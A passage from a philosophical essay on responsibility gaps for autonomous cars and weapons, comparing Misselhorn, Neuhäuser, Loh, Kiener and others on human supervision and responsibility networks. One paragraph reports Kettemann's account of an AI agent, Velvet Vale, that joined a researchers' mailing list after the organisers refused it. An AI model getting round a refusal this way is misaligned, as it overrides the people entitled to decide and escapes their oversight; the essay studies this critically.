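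That is a good way to treat Mrs Weber, but it does not answer Neuhäuser's objection. The system accommodates the disagreement without deliberating about whether Mrs Weber gives privacy too much weight, and it would have served her equally well if she had held the opposite view. The disagreement also returns as soon as someone else is involved. Mrs Weber's daughter may reasonably want a call after an hour, but the designers, not the system, have already made the defensible decision that the mother's wishes come first.

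Misselhorn compares the system to a prosthesis, an extended "moral arm" of its user. The comparison explains well why the system should follow Mrs Weber's values, but it counts against calling the system a moral agent, since we don't usually regard an artificial arm as an agent separate from its user.

This solution does not work for cars, because pedestrians have not agreed to the passenger's values. For systems that affect the public, Misselhorn wants binding laws. She points out that liberal democracies legislate on abortion and assisted dying even though citizens disagree about both. But she sees a difficulty in that those laws let people choose within limits, while a law for cars might have to dictate the choice. One driver might save a child instead of an elderly person, but a law that required every car to do so would look like age discrimination. A law can make a rule legitimate,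 but a car that obeys it is in the same position as Loh's ambulance with a programmed rule.

### Why a human supervisor may not close the gap

Misselhorn takes the responsibility gap seriously, for cars as well as for weapons, because machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. The natural remedy is to keep a human in charge. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when they make all the relevant decisions, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but they watch and can step in.

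The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a version of this for autonomous weapons. His "responsibility advisor" prompts operators to confirm in advance, with their name and duty number, that they are morally responsible for the operation. One person can stop an attack that the system has selected, but a second person must also authorise any attack that overrides the system.

Misselhorn doubts that anyone can take on responsibility at the push of a button. People cannot watch a machine for hours and then react within seconds. They often depend on the machine for information about the situation, so they have little basis for overruling it. They also know that it passed many quality checks, which makes it reasonable to trust it over their own doubts. It also seems unfair for the operator to bear all the responsibility and the programmers none. Misselhorn concludes that there is a risk of a responsibility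 gap when a human is on the loop, and that a gap can arise even when a human is in the loop.

The argument about attention applies to cars almost unchanged. A safety driver who has had nothing to do for three hours is unlikely to prevent a sudden swerve. The argument about information is weaker because the driver can look through the windscreen, although a remote supervisor cannot.

The argument from unfairness is harder to accept. Misselhorn says that programmers should bear part of the responsibility, and perhaps most of it, because their algorithms are decisive for what the system does. But she argued earlier that the chess program's programmers do not decide its moves. She can probably hold both views if programmers are responsible for the method and not for each result. In the case of the learning car, however, the method was sound and the testing careful. Blaming the safety driver would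 be unfair, but that gives us no reason to blame the programmers, so the responsibility gap remains.

### Decisions about life and death

Misselhorn draws three guidelines from these problems. Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it. They should not decide whether humans live or die. Humans must always take responsibility "in a substantial sense", which presumably excludes Arkin's button. The last guideline is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, but it does not determine who is to blame once one has arisen.

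Misselhorn defends the ban on decisions about life and death separately, by arguing that there is no moral duty to kill in war. Even if soldiers may kill an enemy, they are not obliged to, so someone must decide whether to kill and take responsibility for that choice. Mercy would be a mistake if killing were a duty, so she thinks her argument also supports the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who values the human ability to hold fire, for example when an enemy soldier is naked and defenceless.

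Arkin would let a weapon kill only where there is an obligation to do so, and he seems to derive the obligation from military necessity. Misselhorn replies that his scale of necessity has five degrees, while a duty either binds or does not. It is not obvious that duties lack degrees, since a promise to drive a friend to hospital binds more strongly than a promise to meet for coffee. Rescue cases also raise a problem for her premise. She says there is far more moral pressure to kill a hostage-taker to save the hostage than to kill in self-defence. A soldier who can stop a massacre only by shooting may be in the same position, and then a duty to kill seems quite plausible.

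Misselhorn extends the argument to cars programmed to minimise the harm in an unavoidable crash. Their software has to specify whom to hit, so it selects targets somewhat as a weapon does. Programming cars this way presupposes a duty to injure or kill innocent people to prevent something worse. Such a duty is in tension with a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that shooting down a hijacked airliner always violates the dignity of its passengers. Some lawyers reply that killing the innocent remains wrong, but there is still a duty to destroy as few lives as possible. Misselhorn objects that the intended victims would keep their right to defend themselves, so one person would have a duty to do what another has a right to prevent.

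The learning car differs because nobody programmed it to choose a victim. Only the demand for human responsibility applies to it, not the argument about duty. The two cases are not sharply distinct, however. As Misselhorn notes, a technical setting can protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians without anyone describing it as a moral decision. If every such setting counts as a decision about life and death, her guideline seems to rule out self-driving cars altogether, though she says only that we should consider autonomous driving carefully.

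### Is it coherent to build moral machines?

Misselhorn argues that whether the car is a moral agent depends on how it works. If it treats a pedestrian as just another object to avoid, it is an agent but not a moral one. If it recognises that people matter more than property and brakes for that reason, it is a moral agent in the functional sense. In both cases the car is not responsible for the death, so deciding whether it is a moral agent does not help settle who is to blame.

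Whether moral agency requires responsibility affects what engineers can sensibly try to build. If moral agency can exist without responsibility, as Misselhorn thinks, building a moral machine is a coherent aim, and we have to decide where to use one. If Neuhäuser is right, engineers can build machines that follow rules people have chosen, but those machines do not act morally. Misselhorn and Neuhäuser could approve the same software for Mrs Weber and still disagree about whether to call it moral.

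Misselhorn warns that the term "artificial morality" could mislead people into accepting machines more than they should. Kettemann's *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* describes an AI agent called Velvet Vale, which joined a mailing list of internet researchers after the organisers had refused it. The agent claimed autonomy "in a limited, functional sense". Kettemann thinks this phrase hides more than it explains, because a private person had provided the technical setup and had probably given the agent its task. Velvet Vale had agency without responsibility, since it could not answer for getting round the refusal, but the person behind it could still be asked about what it did.

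Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being can act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Semler goes further than Misselhorn, who counts consciousness among the marks of full moral agency. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is closer to Neuhäuser, and argues that language models are not moral agents because they do not treat what they produce as their own commitments.

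Misselhorn comes nearest to Neuhäuser when she considers the Kantian idea that morality is a practice in which people make claims on one another and give each other reasons. She grants that functional moral agents cannot really take part in this practice. Neuhäuser would see that as a reason not to call them moral agents, while Misselhorn treats it as a possible reason not to hand moral decisions over to them. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that responsibility and personal relationships give us grounds to reserve certain decisions for humans even if machines can be moral agents.

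## What did Loh take from Neuhäuser, and does a network close the gap?

If a machine cannot answer for the harm it does, the people around it might still divide the responsibility. Loh has worked out how they could do so, starting from an idea of Neuhäuser's.

### What Loh borrowed

Loh traces the term "responsibility network" to Neuhäuser's 2014 essay *Roboter und moralische Verantwortung* ("Robots and Moral Responsibility"). In a note in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2017), Loh remarks that Neuhäuser did not define the term precisely. In the second part of that essay (2018), Loh proposes to adopt the concept and make it more specific. Loh explains in another note there that the concept first appeared in Loh's work in a chapter with Wulf Loh, at his suggestion. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) repeats the acknowledgement to Neuhäuser in English.

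Loh seems to have taken a name and a basic idea from Neuhäuser and to have supplied most of the theory. Loh's networks differ from the responsible groups that Neuhäuser proposed in 2015. He modeled those groups on companies, which make decisions and can answer for them as a unit. Loh's networks are too loose to do this because their members each answer for something different.

### Five elements and three capacities

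Loh holds that every responsibility has five elements. A subject is responsible for an object, to an authority, towards an addressee, and according to normative criteria. A thief, for example, is responsible for the theft of a book, to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code.

The addressee, the least familiar of these, is whoever or whatever gives us a reason to hold someone responsible. Loh cites the saying "no plaintiff, no judge". Unlike a judge, who must be able to assess an answer, an addressee needs no abilities, so even a thing or a violated norm can be one.

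The object can lie in the past or the future. "Humans are responsible for climate change" may mean that they caused it or that they ought to do something about it.

To be responsible, a subject needs three capacities: communication, autonomy and judgement. Autonomy includes knowing the consequences of one's actions, understanding the context, being a person and having some influence over what happens. Judgement includes reflection, reasoning and the ability to make promises and be trusted. People have all of these in varying degrees, so Loh concludes that responsibility comes in degrees too. In a network, each party is responsible to the extent that it has these capacities.

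This rule does not avoid Matthias's argument, because Loh's idea of autonomy includes the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility. The engineers who built the learning car can communicate and judge, but they did not know that it would swerve and could not influence it at that moment. If the capacities must be present in the particular situation, the engineers' share of responsibility for the death is small and may be zero.

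### Road traffic as a network

Loh's examples of responsibility networks are the climate, the global financial market and road traffic. Loh lists six features of such networks. The networks are enormous, and they combine several responsibilities. It is hard to say who the subjects are, or which authority and criteria apply. It may even be unclear whether anyone can define concrete responsibilities. One party can be the subject of one responsibility and the authority for another. Finally, the elements often overlap. When parents are responsible for their children, for example, the children are both the object and the addressee.

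The road-traffic network includes drivers, owners, sellers, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. None of them could answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility. Someone is responsible for moving people safely and quickly, someone else for the pleasing design of roads and pavements, and others for preparing children and young drivers for the moral challenges of traffic.

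Loh does not work through an accident in this way, but for the learning car the scheme might give entries like these:

| Subject | Object | Authority | Addressee | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Testing the car before its release | Licensing authority | Everyone on the road | Safety standards |
| Owner | Installing updates and repairs | A court | Passengers and pedestrians | Traffic law |
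| Driving instructor | Teaching learners how such cars behave | The instructor's conscience | The learners | Moral norms |

Loh argues that the car itself is not a subject in this network, because there are always humans better qualified for that position. The car can still be the object of a responsibility, as it is for the engineers who test it. It can perhaps also be an addressee, though a convincing case is hard to find. If a vandal smashes the car's sensors, the vandal seems answerable to the owner and to the people the car might now hit, but hardly to the car.

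Loh's reason for excluding the car is also weaker than it looks. The engineers are better qualified than the car to answer for the death, but they may still not be qualified enough. If responsibility always goes to the best available candidate in the network, someone will always be held responsible, even when nobody deserves blame.

A note in the 2018 essay suggests that German civil law already contains the beginnings of a responsibility network. The Civil Code divides damages according to the degree of fault. After an accident with a self-driving car, the injured person can first claim from the car's keeper. The keeper may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer, which can then claim from the software company. This is a good way to organise compensation, but like Matthias's insurance scheme, it can work even when nobody deserves blame.

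The chapter with Wulf Loh, *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* (2017), gives the car a larger role. It describes a network of engineers, driver and driving system, and treats the car and its driver as a hybrid system that can assume a shared responsibility, distinct from that of the other parties. But after discussing dilemmas in which every option harms someone, the chapter concludes that as long as there is something like a driver, she must bear the responsibility for moral decisions that traffic rules do not cover.

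If the driver has to answer for the difficult decisions, it is unclear what the car contributes to the shared responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä would say that it cannot contribute anything. The driver's share is also difficult to defend if she has to react within a second, for the reasons Misselhorn gives against relying on human supervisors. It is easier to defend if she made the decision in advance. Loh's 2019 essay mentions such an arrangement, in which users personalise a robot's behaviour within a framework of values fixed by the manufacturer or the law. The driver would then be responsible for her settings, but not for a swerve that none of them required. A driverless taxi would have no driver to hold responsible in this way.

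### How responsible could a robot be?

Loh and Neuhäuser disagree most clearly about machines that have some of the capacities responsibility requires. Neuhäuser rejects the weaker kinds of moral agency that other philosophers have proposed for robots. Loh builds on one of them, Wallach and Allen's functional morality, and asks how far a machine behaves as if it had those capacities.

Two older robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology show how the grading works. Kismet, a robotic head, could babble, move its ears, eyes and lips, and respond to voices. Loh thinks calling it responsible would be like calling an infant or an animal responsible. Cog, the second robot, could learn. After several attempts to move a toy car, it pushed only from the front or behind, because pushing from the side had not worked. Loh compares Cog to a very young child and counts it as a weak case of functional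 responsibility.

Self-driving cars communicate and judge at least as well as Cog, but Loh ranks them lower on the grounds that they cannot learn. This is no longer a good reason, if it ever was. Developers now train the neural networks in driving systems on large amounts of recorded and simulated driving. Still, they usually fix the network before installing it, so an individual car does not change its behaviour on the road. The learning car in the example does change its behaviour, so by Loh's own standard it should rank at least as high as Cog.

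Loh also assumes that machines need non-determined algorithms in order to learn. A determined algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, and a deterministic one also goes through the same steps each time. But a program that outputs random numbers is non-determined and learns nothing, while a neural network can learn by a fixed procedure that would produce the same result if repeated with the same data. Randomness is therefore a poor test for learning, though learning may well matter for responsibility.

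Even a high rank on this scale would not make a machine fully responsible. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, and again at Wulf Loh's suggestion, Loh distinguishes four kinds of autonomy:

- Personal autonomy is the ability to form one's own values and goals.
- Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's moral principles.
- Rational autonomy is the ability to act on the weightiest reasons.
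- Agential autonomy means that outside factors do not completely determine what one does.

Loh expects machines to have, for the foreseeable future, at most something equivalent to rational and agential autonomy. This comes close to Neuhäuser's requirement that a responsible agent be able to assess its own reasons.

In a 2016 overview, Loh wrote that artificial creatures certainly bear no responsibility. Loh softened this slightly in a 2018 essay, repeating the sentence with the qualification "or at least only little". But Loh also wrote there that any responsibility of machines could so far only be legal, social, political or economic, not moral. Loh and Neuhäuser therefore hardly differ on the moral responsibility of present machines.

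Loh and Neuhäuser differ about future machines. Loh imagines very complex machines whose makers would relate to them as parents relate to their almost grown-up children. After an accident, the makers of such a machine might bear less responsibility, but they would always bear some. Sparrow made a similar comparison but excused the programmers altogether. Neuhäuser could accept neither version unless the machine met the full conditions for being a person.

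Loh does not argue enough for the idea of a partial excuse. A bank robber is no less guilty because an accomplice is guilty too, so one party's responsibility does not automatically reduce another's. Parents answer for less as their children grow up because the children understand what they are doing and can decide for themselves. A machine would have to understand and decide in the same way to partly excuse the people around it, and it is doubtful whether behaving as if it understood would be enough.

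### Responsibility that starts with someone else

Everything so far assumes that a subject must have certain capacities. In the 2019 essay, Loh also describes "inclusive" approaches that question this assumption and treat responsibility as something that arises between beings when they interact, rather than a property of any single being. Loh illustrates this with F. Allan Hanson's theory of extended agency. In the example, two people want to kill someone, and one of them chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. Hanson attributes the killing to the people and the car together, since the people could not have done it this way without the car.

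Loh notices a problem in Hanson's account. Hanson says that an extended agent must include a human, because only humans have the will that intentions require, so he returns to the individual capacities he had set out to replace. Loh adds that the relational view does not excuse individuals, but requires us to consider the circumstances when we assess what someone has done. A defender of the traditional view could agree with that.

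Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, go further. They draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins when another person confronts me and demands a response, before any question about my capacities or intentions. They take from Bruno Latour the idea that the other can also be an animal or a thing, for which humans have to speak. On this view, I am responsible, so there is no puzzle about who is, and people should respond first instead of looking for someone to blame.

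This is difficult to reconcile with Loh's theory of networks. In 2018 Loh insisted that we always look for a bearer who is able to carry the responsibility, and dismissed talk of "the system" as an empty phrase. Coeckelbergh and Loh still have a subject, the person who faces the demand, but that person no longer has to qualify by having the right capacities. The rule for sharing responsibility in a network was based on that requirement. They also list network, shared and distributed responsibility among the moderate reforms they consider inadequate. But they say they want to explore the radical alternative, not defend it, so this does not show that Loh has abandoned the network.

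The radical alternative also has difficulty with the learning car, because when the pedestrian's family demands a response, it is not clear which of several hundred people at the company should feel addressed. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that a view based on meeting someone face to face does not easily extend to collective and global problems, which are the problems Loh introduced the network to address.

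### Does sharing responsibility close the gap?

A network can close some gaps. Suppose a test engineer knows the car misreads reflections, and a colleague who plans its routes knows it will pass a glass building every morning. Neither can foresee the accident alone, but they could have foreseen it if the company had arranged for them to talk. The company, or whoever should have arranged this, can then deserve blame. Many real accidents are probably like this.

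The learning car is different because, by assumption, there was no such knowledge to combine. Hakli and Mäkelä note that philosophers have long discussed harms that many people jointly cause but none could foresee, and that some have proposed holding the collective responsible. They think this does not help with learning machines, because the collective also lacks knowledge and control. Misselhorn, too, distinguishes the gap from problems of collective responsibility. A network can only divide responsibility that already exists.

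Loh's own description of networks supports this criticism. If the subjects are hard to identify, and it is unclear whether anyone can define concrete responsibilities, then calling road traffic a network describes the difficulty more than it solves it. Loh's best reply is that the smaller objects have clear subjects. This is true of testing, maintenance and teaching, but not of the death the family wants someone to answer for.

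Nyholm is more optimistic because he does not think the car acts alone. In his comparison of agents, a simple robot can pursue a goal, and a more advanced one can follow rules while doing so. Some agents also act under an authority that can stop them. A responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change its actions. Nyholm sees the car as working under human authority, so he would look for responsibility among the humans in charge, as we do when people work together under supervision.

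He also argues that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who uses a device they know to be dangerous, and that runs on a randomising algorithm, can be responsible for harm they could neither predict nor control. This is a good argument against inferring a responsibility gap from unpredictability alone. But this user, like the driver with epilepsy, is to blame mainly for taking an unreasonable risk, and the makers of the learning car may not have taken one.

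Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin spread responsibility much more widely. They argue that everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes the same small risk on others, and that only bad luck separates users whose cars kill someone from the rest. They would therefore hold all users collectively responsible, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm objects that this might leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target. One could reply that the wish to punish is mistaken if nobody did wrong. In any case, the tax compensates victims but does not identify anyone who deserves blame.

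The boldest reply is that we have too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, bases this on Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver is still morally answerable, because he caused a harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. The child's parents may demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and failed.

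To support this, Kiener uses John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it requires. If I cannot take my children to the beach today, I should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who has failed to keep a child safe should do the next best thing, and a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would show disrespect for the family. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect any of the driver's judgements. Kiener's view seems closer to how most of us would react, although one could say that the driver only has a duty to treat the family decently.

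Kiener then imagines a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all played a part, so many people may be answerable. In Loh's terms, each of them is a subject, the death is the object and the family is the addressee. The network lacked people who have to answer for the death itself. Kiener can supply them because he does not require that they foresaw the death or were at fault.

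But for the same reason, he does not close Matthias's gap. Kiener separates being answerable from deserving blame, and people who took proper care can escape blame by showing that they did. If none of them was at fault, they all owe the family an answer but none deserves blame. Kiener also recognises that dealing with so many answerable people is a practical problem. The family might find it worse to hear thirty engineers each say they did their best than to hear from one lorry driver.

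### Preventing the next accident

Networks are more useful for deciding who should do what next, which can be a separate question from who is to blame. Nyholm describes two accidents from 2016 after which the companies took different positions on who was responsible, but both accepted that they had to make another accident less likely. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and nobody was hurt. Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. In May, a Tesla on autopilot collided with a lorry that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised to improve its equipment.

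After the pedestrian's death, the maker of the learning car should find out what the car had learned and correct it in every other car. The owner should install the correction, and the licensing authority should ask whether cars ought to go on learning in traffic at all. These duties, like those in Young's and David Miller's theories, do not depend on guilt. Loh's rule works well here, because the parties with the most knowledge and influence should do the most.

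These duties also affect who deserves blame later. Once the first pedestrian has died, the makers know that the manoeuvre is dangerous. If they leave the car unchanged and it kills someone else in the same way, they cannot say that nobody could have foreseen it. A network that assigns such duties clearly can prevent a second responsibility gap over the same mistake. It cannot prevent a gap when the car makes a new mistake, which may keep happening if the car keeps learning.
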